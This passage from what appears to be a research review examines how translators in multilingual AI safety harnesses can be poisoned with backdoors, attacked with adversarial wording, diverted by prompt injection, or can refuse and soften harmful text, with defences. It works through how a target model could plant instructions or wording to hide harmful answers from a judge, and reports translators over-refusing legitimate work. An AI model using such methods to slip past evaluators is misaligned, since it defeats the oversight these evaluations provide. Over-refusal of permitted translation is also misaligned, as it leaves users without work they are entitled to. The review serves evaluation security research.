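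Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that harmful behaviour planted in pretraining text can survive clean post-training. They pretrained models of three sizes on poisoned text, then used clean post-training to make them agents that type commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to give a harmful command in response to a trigger, which in one version was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with this trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With an artificial trigger that never appears in ordinary text, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tests of ability and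 almost never gave the command without a trigger.

These figures would overstate the risk for a translator, because a harness usually translates each response once, not 32 times. The poison also came to about 100 million tokens (words or word fragments), compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly's 2025 study. But Hu and colleagues found some success in the largest model with 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens.

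Their result appears to conflict with the earlier finding that clean fine-tuning nearly erased a planted translation. The most likely reason is that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same task with a dataset that was larger than the original and usually included correct examples of the poisoned word. Post-training a language model takes much less text than pretraining it, and the clean text may never contradict the planted association. Model size may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned from planted online discussions to favour one of two names. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this effect after instruction training, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The effect was a general preference with no trigger, so clean text about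 the two names could have counteracted it.

Researchers also disagree about whether poison in a language model spreads between languages, as it did from Malay to Indonesian. *TuBA* (2024) reports that poisoning the instruction-training data in one or two languages affected many others, with success rates above 90% in several languages. The models included GPT-4o, and one planted behaviour was refusing to answer, which in a translator would leave a gap in the text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test that poisoned 10% of the English or Chinese examples, and found transfer "largely ineffective" in the models it covered. Judges may have the same weakness as translators, since Beniwal, Panda and colleagues compromised multilingual toxicity classification by poisoning data in one language (*Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*).

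None of these studies planted a mistranslation in a general language model and then used the model as a translator. They make such an attack plausible but don't show how well it would work. Another gap is poisoning in pretraining runs of trillions of tokens, which *Gaperon* (2025), a paper introducing a set of English and French models, calls "largely unexplored". Its developers planted harmless triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German, so that other researchers can study the problem.

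### What it would take to change a safety result

A poisoned translator hides a harmful response only if the response contains the trigger (share *t* of harmful responses), the translator makes the planted change (share *a* of those), and the change makes the judge pass a response it would otherwise have flagged (share *v* of the changed responses). The share of harmful responses hidden is therefore *t·a·v*. The poisoning experiments measured only *a*.

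Suppose the trigger is the name of a chemical that appears in 5% of harmful responses, the translator makes the planted change 90% of the time, and half of the changes alter the verdict. The evaluation then misses about 2% of the harmful responses it would otherwise have caught (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5). If the name appears in 90% of harmful responses to questions about that chemical, the evaluation misses about 40% of the ones it would have caught there. A poisoned translator would therefore do little to make a model look safer overall, but it could hide much of one kind of harm.

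The value of t depends on the trigger. Poisoning research often uses odd strings of characters that no target model would write by chance. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies rarely specify how text containing the trigger would get into a real system. The file paths used by Hu and colleagues are more worrying because they could appear in normal work. In a safety test, the subject's own vocabulary could also act as a trigger. A developer who controlled the target model could train it to write an artificial trigger in its harmful responses, but would also have to corrupt the evaluator's translator.

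This condition is easier to meet with prompts, because many test sets are public and an attacker can know months in advance which phrases a translator will have to handle. Softening a dangerous request, for example by changing "break into" to "open", would make the target model look safe. Native speakers who check the translated prompts, as they did in the joint exercise by government institutes, would have a good chance of noticing the change.

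The value of v is probably low for most of the changes in these experiments. A judge that reads full instructions for making a weapon will still recognise them if one word is wrong. Truncation would remove more, but the translators that Li and colleagues poisoned learned from single sentences. In a harness that translates one sentence at a time, only the rest of the sentence containing the trigger would disappear. To hide a long response, an attacker would have to corrupt the translation of the harmful words wherever they appear, or use a trigger that occurs in nearly every sentence. Short responses are more vulnerable, because one added word can turn "mix" into "never mix".

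These papers tested translators and language models on their own, and none documents a poisoned translator in a safety harness. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because other people would have little chance of detecting the poisoning if an evaluator published percentages without the original responses.

### Defences during training

Because correct and planted examples compete, the simplest defence is for developers to add verified correct translations of phrases that an attacker might choose, as Xu and colleagues suggest. Developers would have to guess the phrases, and a company that trains a general translator can't check every name and product. An evaluator is better placed, because the test covers known subjects with a limited vocabulary. Anyone who runs a translator locally could fine-tune it on correct translations of those terms. The new data would need careful checking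 too, because 32 planted pairs were enough to corrupt a strong system during fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues tried repeating the genuine sentence pairs during training with back-translation so that the English-only text had less influence. This gave partial protection but lowered BLEU scores by more than two points. In the larger system, the attack with checked omissions still succeeded 43% of the time when each genuine pair appeared eight times.

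Filtering the data before training has worked better against some attacks. In *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2022) matched each phrase with its apparent translation, then used a language model to test whether removing or replacing words in the translation made the sentence more fluent. If it often did, they discarded the training pairs containing that translation. In German-to-English systems, the filter cut the average success rate of attacks that inserted a single word from 89% to 20%, with no meaningful loss of translation quality. It was weaker against attacks that replaced a correct translation, because a sentence with "stop" in place of "help" is still fluent. It caught fewer than 12% of those planted pairs and cut the success rate only from 58% to 41%. This is a serious gap for an evaluator, because replacing a harmful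 word with a mild one is the obvious way to soften a response.

Results also varied widely between phrases. In Czech-to-English systems, the filter barely affected longer insertions, which succeeded 78% of the time without it and 76% with it. Good language models and word-matching tools are harder to find for low-resource languages, which need the protection most. The language model that does the filtering is also another helper that someone could compromise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider a simultaneous attack on the filter and the translator very unlikely.

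Li and colleagues designed a separate defence against truncation. It looks for words that fit poorly with the rest of a sentence and checks how much they change the model's representation of the sentence's meaning. They report that it identified triggers effectively, but they tested it only against their own attack. For language models, Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data, continuing to train on clean text, and searching the finished model for planted behaviour, but they leave testing these defences to future work.

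Most of these measures are available only to whoever trains the translator. An evaluator who downloads a model can fine-tune it but often can't inspect all of its training data. One who pays for a remote translation service can do neither, and has to rely on the vendor or test the finished translator. A general quality score like BLEU would almost certainly miss the problem.

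## Can the text being translated make the translator go wrong?

An attacker may be able to make a translator mistranslate a particular text just by controlling that text, whereas poisoning the translator requires access to its training data. In a multilingual harness, the target model controls the text because its answer is the translator's input.

Security researchers call a text an adversarial input if someone has altered it so that a model mishandles it while a person still reads it normally. The text's spelling or word choice may cause a translator to fail. If the translator is a general language model, it may also fail by following an instruction in the text.

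### From typing errors to changed meanings

The earliest studies looked at spelling. In 2018 Belinkov and Bisk showed that both natural and artificial typing errors could break neural translators, and Ebrahimi and colleagues studied altered characters that year. Later researchers replaced words with similar ones, or searched for changes that would remove a chosen word from the translation. In 2020 Wallace and colleagues found a single snippet of text that caused mistranslations when appended to any input. This history comes from Sarizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*.

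Most of these studies measured how much worse the translation became. A safety evaluator's narrower worry is that a harmful text will look harmless once translated. Sarizadeh and colleagues came closer to addressing this with a method called ACT (Altering Class of Translation), which they tried on film reviews and news items.

Suppose a translator T turns an English sentence x into T(x), and a classifier F assigns the translation to a class, such as positive or negative. ACT looks for a sentence x′ that means nearly the same as x and satisfies

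F(T(x′)) ≠ F(T(x))

If T were a harness's translator and F its judge, a harmful answer that met this condition would pass as safe. ACT searches by trial and error. It finds the words that matter most to the translation and its class, replaces them with words of similar meaning, and sends each new version to the translator. It uses the translator's output but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

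In one example, an English review called a film "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". After ACT changed "desperate" to "upsetting", the review was still negative in English, but the French translation described something light and moving, and the classifier labelled it positive.

### Which of the two models failed?

A changed label doesn't prove that the translator made a mistake. An older attack changed the same review to "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting". The French translation was accurate and still negative, but the classifier labelled it positive. In a safety evaluation, a mistake by either the translator or the judge would produce the same wrong verdict, but the evaluator would have to replace whichever one made it.

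Sarizadeh and colleagues took three precautions to make sure they were testing the translator. They continued the search until the new translation differed substantially from the old one, with a BLEU score below 40 between them, and the classifier scored the wrong class highest by a clear margin. They then used a second classifier, which had no part in the search, to check whether the attack had succeeded.

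When the search stopped as soon as the first classifier's label changed, the second classifier confirmed a change for 28.1% of the reviews. With both stricter stopping conditions, the rate rose to 40.2%, which makes it less likely that the search mainly exploited quirks of the first classifier.

The table shows success rates for ACT with two methods of choosing replacement words, TextFooler and BAE. The last column gives the best result from older attacks, which were designed only to damage the translation. All the translators worked from English.

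| Text and translator | ACT with TextFooler | ACT with BAE | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Marian, into French | 40.2% | 38.1% | 10.2% |
| Film reviews, Marian, into German | 40.8% | 31.6% | 12.4% |
| Film reviews, mBART50, into French | 39.4% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| News items, Marian, into French | 22.8% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| News items, Marian, into German | 18.4% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
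| News items, mBART50, into French | 27.9% | 9.1% | 5.3% |

The results are directly relevant to garak, whose default local translators are Marian models. But 40% is probably too high an estimate of how often the translator was at fault. TextFooler changed about a fifth of the words in the film reviews, and some of the changes affected the English meaning. In one review, a "solidly entertaining little film" became a "solidly goofy" one, and the French version called the film disgusting. That is a bad translation, but the change to "goofy" had already altered the English meaning somewhat. An English classifier put only 72% of the altered reviews in the same class as the originals. When Sarizadeh and colleagues required the English class to stay the same, the success rate fell from 40.2% to 33.9%.

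They also asked volunteers fluent in French to label 80 translations from successful attacks, and concluded that most did have the sentiment the classifier had assigned. Their figure for this, 71.3%, is hard to interpret because they describe it as agreement with the dataset's original labels, which would mean that people saw no change of sentiment in most of the translations. The attack worked on about 29% of the reviews if 71.3% of the successes were genuine, but on only about 12% if 28.7% were.

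The news results are probably a better guide to a safety evaluation than the film review results. One adjective can decide whether a short review is positive, but the topic of a news item and the harm in a set of instructions usually depend on many words. The news items were also longer, averaging 43 words compared with 17 for one of the two sets of reviews.

### The case that translators are robust

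In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tried several kinds of attack on Marian and mBART50 models, including English-to-Russian ones, and found the models only slightly vulnerable.

They compared the change in the input with the change in the output. If x is the original sentence, x′ the altered one, and y and y′ their translations, the damage caused by the translator is roughly

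similarity(x, x′) − similarity(y, y′)

A result near zero means the translation changed about as much as the source did, so the translator handled the distorted sentence correctly. On chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.09 for an attack aimed at the BLEU score and 0.13 for one that used the model's internal gradients to choose replacement words. The crudest attack, which imitated typing errors and swapped characters or words, had the largest effect, at 0.25. But on two measures designed to reflect meaning, none of the three attacks produced a difference above 0.06.

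Character changes also tend to leave visible damage in the translation. When Burnyshev and colleagues scrambled the letters in a sentence about petrol consumption, the translator returned mostly the same scrambled letters. A judge model might pass such text as harmless, but anyone reading it would see that something had gone wrong.

The two papers' results don't really conflict, because they measure different things. Burnyshev and colleagues measured changes in wording and meaning on a continuous scale, but didn't check whether the translation's class had changed. If a 20-word translation loses the word "not", 95% of the words remain, but the sentence means the opposite. Attacks designed only to damage the translation also did poorly in the tests by Sarizadeh and colleagues, changing the class at most 15% of the time. The higher rates came from attacks that searched for a change of class,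 one sentence at a time.

ACT's stopping rule requires the new translation to differ a lot from the old one, so the search may miss a long translation that has lost only the word "not". An evaluator would worry most about this kind of error because the rest of the translation would look normal. Neither paper shows how easy it is to cause.

The results from Burnyshev and colleagues are more relevant to accidental errors, such as ordinary typing mistakes in a target model's answer, and they are fairly reassuring. ACT shows that an adversary who can keep trying until something works has much better odds of making the translator go wrong.

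### Instructions inside the text

A general-purpose language model may follow an instruction in the text it is translating, so an attacker can use prompt injection without searching for words that break the translation.

*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) tested whether models would still translate a question when the text also told them to answer it instead. The models tested, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, are now old. Larger models were sometimes easier to divert than smaller ones, and English text diverted models more than text in other languages. A translated question should end in a question mark. With the added instruction, 63% of outputs from German into English did, compared with 49% from English into German. Without the instruction, the figures were 90% and 73%, so a question alone was sometimes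 enough to divert the models.

In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, the same researchers (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) then tested the systems in the 2024 translation competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. They gave each system a set of factual questions, first unchanged and then with several kinds of injected text. A GPT-4o-mini judge classified each output as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the results when the injected text was a direct instruction to answer, except for the fourth column, which covers the unchanged questions.

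| Type of system | Translated | Answered | Answered with no injection | Ended in a question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 48% | 46% | 6% | 62% |
| Language models fine-tuned to translate | 65% | 26% | 6% | 95% |
| Commercial online systems | 76% | 14% | 7% | 94% |
| Other competition entries | 40% | 22% | 6% | 72% |

The general models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. They translated ordinary questions about as well as the commercial systems did, so their poor results came from the injected instruction. The low scores in the last row are harder to interpret, because the judge accepted only 62% of those systems' outputs as translations even without an injection.

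These percentages also depend on a helper model, the judge, which seems to have made many mistakes. It labelled 6% or 7% of outputs as answers when nobody had asked for an answer, and the rate was almost the same for every type of system, which suggests false positives. With the injected instruction, it labelled 26% of the outputs from fine-tuned language models as answers, but 95% of all outputs from these models ended in a question mark, so at least 21% ended in a question mark and were still labelled as answers. Some of these may have been odd mixtures, but many were probably translations.

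The comparison between types of system is more reliable than the individual rates, because two measures show a difference of the same size. According to the judge, the general models answered 32 percentage points more often than the commercial systems, and 32 points fewer of their outputs ended in a question mark.

The commercial systems lost much of this advantage when the injected text made the translation task look finished before asking for an answer. The judge then judged 32% of their outputs to contain an answer, compared with 39% for the general models. Across all the systems, better translators tended to resist the attacks better, but the relationship was weak.

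### Results from 2026

A commercial service can become more vulnerable when its owner replaces the model behind it. In February 2026, users found that Google Translate sometimes answered a question in the text if they added an instruction to answer it. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* attributes this to Google's switch to its Gemini language models in late 2025. According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), the problem affected the new Advanced mode, and users could avoid it by switching to Classic mode.

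The LessWrong forum post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* describes a replication on 7 February in which Google Translate answered one of the questions about half the time. Several commenters couldn't reproduce the effect, and one saw it in a desktop browser but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. Google may have been giving different users different translators. These reports are about the public website, not the paid service that garak can use, but an evaluator who relies on a remote translator could face the same uncertainty.

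Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published more systematic results in *BASIS* in August. They tested six publicly downloadable models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on four tasks. Each attack tried to make the model output a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The researchers also varied the developer's prompt, from one that only described the task to one that marked off the text, repeated the task after it and told the model to ignore any instructions inside it. The table gives the share of 500 attacks that succeeded against the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

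| Task | Plainest prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 88.6% | 38.0% |
| Summarising | 99.8% | 6.2% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 91.6% | 0.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 52.4% | 3.6% |

A careful prompt almost solved the problem for the other three tasks but not for translation, which was also the least robust task on average across the six models. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to reproduce a text faithfully is more likely to act on instructions in it. A translator also can't avoid an instruction by leaving it out, as a summariser can, because a correct translation has to include it.

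Summarising with a plain prompt failed almost completely. This matters for agent evaluations that use a summariser, but an evaluator can apparently fix most of the problem by writing a better prompt.

Larger models weren't automatically safer. With the plainest prompt, Qwen3-32B was easier to divert, averaged over the four tasks, than the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family, but with the strongest prompt it was much harder to divert. This fits Sun and Miceli-Barone's earlier finding that size can make a translator more vulnerable. Qin and colleagues think that larger models, being better at following instructions, are more likely to follow whichever instruction is clearer. Their tests didn't include the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

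They also built a detector that measures how the model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the text. It identified injected instructions almost perfectly in all six models, but was less accurate at predicting whether the model would follow them. With Qwen3-32B translating under the strongest prompt, the full system let through 10% of all attacks and needlessly blocked 38% of the attacks that the model would have resisted.

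For an evaluator, detecting the instruction is probably enough, because a person can then read the original answer. Automatic blocking would leave the most suspicious responses without a verdict. The detector needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can't protect someone who sends text to a remote service.

### What a target model would have to do

Prompt injection could substantially change a safety result. In the earlier example, 10% of the target model's responses are harmful and the harness reports 8.6%. Suppose every harmful response contained an instruction that diverted the translator 38% of the time, and the diverted output always looked harmless. The share of harmful responses that survive translation would fall from 80% to about 50%, and the reported rate would fall to 6.1%. If the instruction worked 88.6% of the time, the success rate for the plainest prompt, the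 harness would report 2.8%, close to the 2% it reports for a harmless model.

That calculation assumes the target model writes such instructions, but all the attacks in these studies came from researchers. ACT sent many versions of each sentence to the translator and took about 27 seconds per review on two high-end processors. In an ordinary evaluation, the target model writes its answer once, sees no translation and may not know a translator is involved.

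*Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much seeing the translations helps a model write text that is hard to translate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote text meant to be difficult for a translator, and automatic measures scored the translations from 0 to 100. Ordinary text scored about 89 on average. Text that the model wrote without trying it on a translator scored 79, and choosing the worst-translated of ten such texts lowered the score to 73. When the model could see each translation and revise the text over ten rounds, the final score was 52.

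Even without feedback, a language model can make a translator's work somewhat harder. But Zouhar and colleagues measured difficulty, not whether the translation hid anything harmful. Professional human translators also found the texts difficult. The most difficult texts had an average naturalness rating of 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for ordinary text. A target model that wrote this unnaturally would attract attention if anyone read its answers.

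Training could give a model feedback that a single evaluation doesn't. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a model to score well on a translated safety test, training will reward wording that comes out milder in translation as well as answers that are actually safer, even if the developer doesn't intend this. None of these studies tested whether models learn such wording, and refusing may be easier to learn than a translator's weaknesses.

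A developer wouldn't necessarily need the evaluator's own translator to find texts that mislead it. The altered reviews that ACT found by attacking one English-to-French model also changed the class 25% to 32% of the time on two other translators, one of which translated into German. For news items, the rate was about 14%. The difficult texts also transferred partially. Those written against one of four translators scored between 45 and 59 on that translator and between 56 and 71 on the others. Keeping the choice of translator secret therefore gives an evaluator some protection, but not much.

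Long answers are probably harder to disguise with word changes than with injected instructions. ACT worked on short texts, but a harmful answer may run to dozens of sentences. If an attack had an independent 40% chance of succeeding on each sentence, it would succeed on all five sentences of a short answer only about 1% of the time, and the judge might need only one unaffected sentence to recognise the harm. An injected instruction could affect the whole answer if the harness translates that answer in a single prompt. Translating one sentence at a time would limit the damage, but the translator would lose context that helps it choose the right words.

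An injected instruction is also easier to find afterwards in the original text than ACT's word changes, because it has to be readable to the translator. A reviewer who knows the language would notice a sentence addressed to a translator in the middle of an answer about explosives.

This problem can also arise without a hostile target model. Test prompts have to be translated before they reach the target model, usually from English, the language Sun and Miceli-Barone found most distracting. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, which consist largely of instructions to ignore earlier instructions. A general language model used as the translator may follow one of these instructions instead of translating it. The target model would then receive the translator's reply instead of the test prompt, and would probably answer it harmlessly.

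## When do translators and other helpers drop or soften the content a test is looking for?

A translator can lose harmful content even when nobody has poisoned its training data or put an instruction in the text. Developers train most general language models to avoid writing harmful text, and an accurate translation of a harmful answer is itself harmful text. Translators also make ordinary mistakes, and insults and coded language are easy to mistranslate.

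These losses count as silent sanitisation if the final score doesn't show them. The table lists four ways they happen and what someone could later find in the harness's logs.

| What happens | What the judge receives | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The translator refuses | An apology such as "I can't translate this" | The apology, saved as if it were the translation |
| The translator softens the text | A fluent, milder answer | None, unless someone compares it with the original |
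| The translator leaves out a passage (under-translation) | A fluent, incomplete answer | Sometimes an unusually short translation |
| The provider's filter blocks the request | Nothing, or an error message | An empty field or error code, if the harness keeps it |

### How a refusal becomes a pass

Suppose the target model answers the Japanese request about the email account with working instructions. The harness sends them to a general language model for translation, but the translator replies in English, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this." The harness receives text and no error, so it saves this refusal as the English translation of the answer.

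A detector then searches the apology for harmful words and finds none, so a harness that counts this as a pass records a safe answer. A judge model wouldn't help, because it would correctly rate the apology harmless.

A refusal detector could compound the error by attributing the translator's refusal to the target model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) uses a rule that counts a response as a refusal, and the attack as a failure, if the response contains any phrase from a fixed list. The translator's apology would probably contain one. garak's simplest refusal detector also searches for stock phrases, so it could make the same mistake. The log would contain the Japanese instructions beside the English apology, but the attack success rate would count the attack as a failure.

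A translator can refuse the test prompt as well, in which case the target model receives only an apology.

Researchers classify failed outputs in different ways. In *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs*, Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz (2026) took a point off a model's safety score for a failed answer, such as one that was cut off or in the wrong language, and the same amount for engaging with harmful content. A failed answer therefore can't raise the score, but a model may look unsafe just because it is bad at Portuguese.

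*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models refused harmful requests when different parts of the request were in Chinese or Spanish. Three of its four main differences were about 5.3 percentage points. The study treated empty outputs as missing. Counting ten empty outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash as non-refusals would have inflated the headline result by 1.0 to 1.5 points, even though the model gave about 1,700 outputs in that part of the study.

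A plain "not harmful" label can hide several kinds of failure. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had a model examine 200 answers in Chinese or Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful. The answers came from four small models. Only 40% were real refusals, while in 51.5% the small model had given up because of the language or produced nothing usable. These were failures of the models being tested, but a translator's failure would get the same label.

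### How often translators refuse

The most detailed measurements come from *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether translating text into English helps a classifier find toxic content, meaning insults, abuse and hate speech. The test sets covered 17 languages and were mostly social media posts and online comments that people had already labelled. The translators were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and NLLB, a model that only translates.

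Bell and colleagues noticed that general language models sometimes refused to translate toxic text, and measured how often Llama 3.1 8B did so. They counted an output as a refusal only if Minos, a refusal classifier, gave it a probability above 95%. The table gives upper limits taken from the scales of their chart.

| Original language | Share of texts refused |
|---|---|
| Thai | Up to 20% |
| Hindi, Spanish, French, Portuguese, German, Italian, Turkish, Russian | Up to 5% |
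| Hebrew, Ukrainian, Arabic, Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Amharic | Up to 0.3% |

These rates are shares of all the texts, including harmless ones. If a quarter of the texts in a test set were toxic and the translator refused only toxic ones, an overall rate of 5% would mean that it refused a fifth of the toxic texts. Most of the test sets also came from different sources with different definitions of toxicity, so the high Thai rate may be due to the tweets in the Thai set rather than the language.

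People then checked a sample of the outputs that Minos flagged as refusals in five languages. All the sampled outputs in Thai and German were real refusals, but only 75% were in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Arabic. The last three samples must have been tiny. The Ukrainian set, for example, has 5,000 texts, so a refusal rate of 0.3% means at most 15 flagged outputs. False alarms would make the true refusal rates in these languages even lower. But nobody checked the unflagged outputs, so the refusal rate leaves out any translation that softened or dropped an insult.

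Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on ordinary translation examples. This lowered the refusal rate in every language, and human checkers found that every sampled text had a valid translation. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of text on the web, but got worse in some low-resource languages. The original model had refused almost nothing in most of those low-resource languages, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove, and any loss of translation quality would have outweighed the benefit.

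Refusals as common as those in Thai would noticeably change the result of a safety evaluation. In the earlier example, 10% of responses are harmful and the harness reports 8.6%. If the translator refused a fifth of the harmful responses it had previously translated well, the reported rate would fall to about 7.3%.

Larger and newer models seem to refuse much less often. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate 300 harmful requests into Chinese, it declined once. GPT-5.4-mini translated all 296 harmful requests from Nawal and colleagues into both Hindi and Igbo.

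However, a one-sentence request is milder than a full set of instructions, and a harness has to translate both. Nawal and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to translate 296 web pages that directly assisted with harmful tasks, telling it not to refuse, summarise or add warnings. The provider's filter blocked a few pages, so they used GPT-4.1 for those. Two judge models found that 97% to nearly 100% of the translated pages in each language kept the harmful details. This is good evidence that a recent model can translate harmful text faithfully, although the judges came from the same company as the translator. The pages were also translated from English, whereas an evaluator mostly needs harmful answers translated into English.

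### Refusals on a related task

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite English hate speech politely while keeping its meaning. Like translation, this is a legitimate task that requires the model to process offensive text. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers counted answers with added moral advice as refusals, so some of the refusals may still have contained the rewritten text. The models were fairly old and mostly small, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

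Texts about nationality were overrepresented among the refusals by a factor of 1.63, texts about religion by 1.49 and texts about political ideology by 1.36. The models also tended to refuse the more toxic texts. If translators behave the same way, an evaluator should report bounds that account for the missing verdicts instead of dropping the refused items.

The GDELT Project's blog post *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* reports that language models refuse to translate news about subjects such as discrimination, indigenous peoples and non-Western religions far more often than other news. Someone reading only the translations would not see the refused stories. The post gives no figures, but the bias it describes is similar to the one that Im and colleagues measured.

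Im and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini refused much less often when another model, Qwen-MT, first translated the English text into Chinese. On one dataset, the refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. They attribute this to safety training that works less well in Chinese. Another possibility is that the translator softened some of the hate speech, leaving less to refuse. Their general quality scores for the translator suggest that it preserved most of the meaning, but such scores can stay high even when an insult has been softened.

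### Filters outside the model

A provider's content filter, which is separate from the model, can block translations even in an ordinary test set. *MultiSlav* (2025), a paper about translation between Slavic languages, reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations (0.55%) and Google's PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%). The researchers read the source sentences for these missing translations, and all of them touched on subjects such as drugs, explosives, sexual content or racial stereotypes. Few sentences in the test set were about such subjects, so the share of missing translations would probably be much higher in a set of harmful answers.

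The output language also mattered. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" correctly into Polish, but its filter blocked the translation into Czech. An evaluator who checks a translation service in one language can't assume it will work in another. Both models are old, so current filters may behave differently.

Software can easily detect an empty output. The harness can still record a pass, though, if it sends the empty text to the detector, which will find no harmful words.

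### Harm lost or added without a refusal

Researchers have studied for years how translation can change a text's toxicity. In 2023, Costa-jussà and colleagues examined this across many languages and released a word-based toxicity detector for 200 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which introduces translation models for 1,600 languages, distinguishes deleted toxicity, where the translation has fewer toxic items than the source, from added toxicity, where it has more.

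*Omnilingual MT* concentrates on added toxicity because most users of translation systems mind an added insult more than a missing one. Safety evaluators usually care more about toxicity that the translation leaves out. A developer who measures only added toxicity could unknowingly make a translator that softens toxic content too much.

Nawal and colleagues measured how much of the harmful content in short English requests remained after GPT-5.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini translated them into other languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each translation with its source.

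| Language | Meaning and harmful intent both intact | Harmful intent intact |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 74.0% | 93.6% |
| Swahili | 91.2% | 98.0% |
| Lao | 88.5% | 97.6% |
| Haitian Creole | 96.6% | 100% |

About 19 of the 296 Igbo requests had lost at least some of their harmful intent. No native speakers checked the translations, so some of these may be mistakes by Gemini.

The bad translations had a modest effect on the study's main result, which was that models opened a web page to help with a harmful request 27.5 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. Among the 202 requests whose Igbo translations all three judge models accepted as accurate, the difference was 23.3 points. Poor translation may have caused up to about 15% of the original difference, though the smaller set also contained a different mix of requests.

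The researchers also tested translation into English, the direction that matters most for a harness. They had NLLB translate answers from four languages and had the same GPT-4o judge label both the originals and the translations. The table combines the results of their two experiments.

| Language | Answers | Harmful in the original | Of these, safe in English | Safe in the original but harmful in English |
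|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 332 | 157 | 18 | 51 |
| Swahili | 319 | 161 | 16 | 26 |
| Lao | 75 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 37 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 802 | 392 | 38 | 90 |

Translation changed the judge's label from harmful to safe for about 10% of the answers it had labelled harmful in the original language. The effect was larger in the other direction, with 22% of the safe labels changing to harmful.

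Where the labels changed, it's unclear which one was right, because no native speakers labelled these answers. GPT-4o may read Igbo poorly and have missed harm that became obvious in English, or NLLB may have made harmless answers sound worse. The choice of translator also mattered. For Igbo answers to Igbo requests, the judge gave the same label to the original, the NLLB translation and a translation by Microsoft's service only 60% of the time.

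Disguised language may be even harder to translate. *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (2026) examines a Chinese internet slang that can disguise toxic remarks, for example by replacing words with others that sound the same. Every model tested translated disguised toxic text worse than safe text. The cause may have been the disguise rather than the toxicity, but a translator would face both if a target model wrote toxic remarks in slang. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) also describes the loss of implicit toxicity in translation as an unsolved problem for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore.

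These results don't show how often translators omit harmful passages rather than soften them. Some of the checks by Nawal and colleagues counted a missing method and a changed action as the same kind of failure. In the earlier test by Wang and colleagues, commercial services dropped an insult from five of six translations, which shows that omission happens, but the test used a single sentence.

### What an evaluator would lose without the translator

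Judging answers in their original language would avoid all these problems, but results from Bell and colleagues suggest that it would often make detection worse. They measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

When no classifier had been trained on the same kind of text in the same language, translating first gave the better result in 13 of 16 languages. The improvement was sometimes large, from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.75 to 0.96 in Turkish. But in four of the 13 languages (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both methods scored below 0.5, so neither beat guessing. That leaves nine languages in which translating first was the better method and also beat guessing.

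The comparison also used the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, chosen after the results were known. This favored translation, which had more combinations to choose from. Translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both methods used the same fixed classifier, so the selection doesn't explain much of its advantage. However, translation beat purpose-trained classifiers in only three of seven languages.

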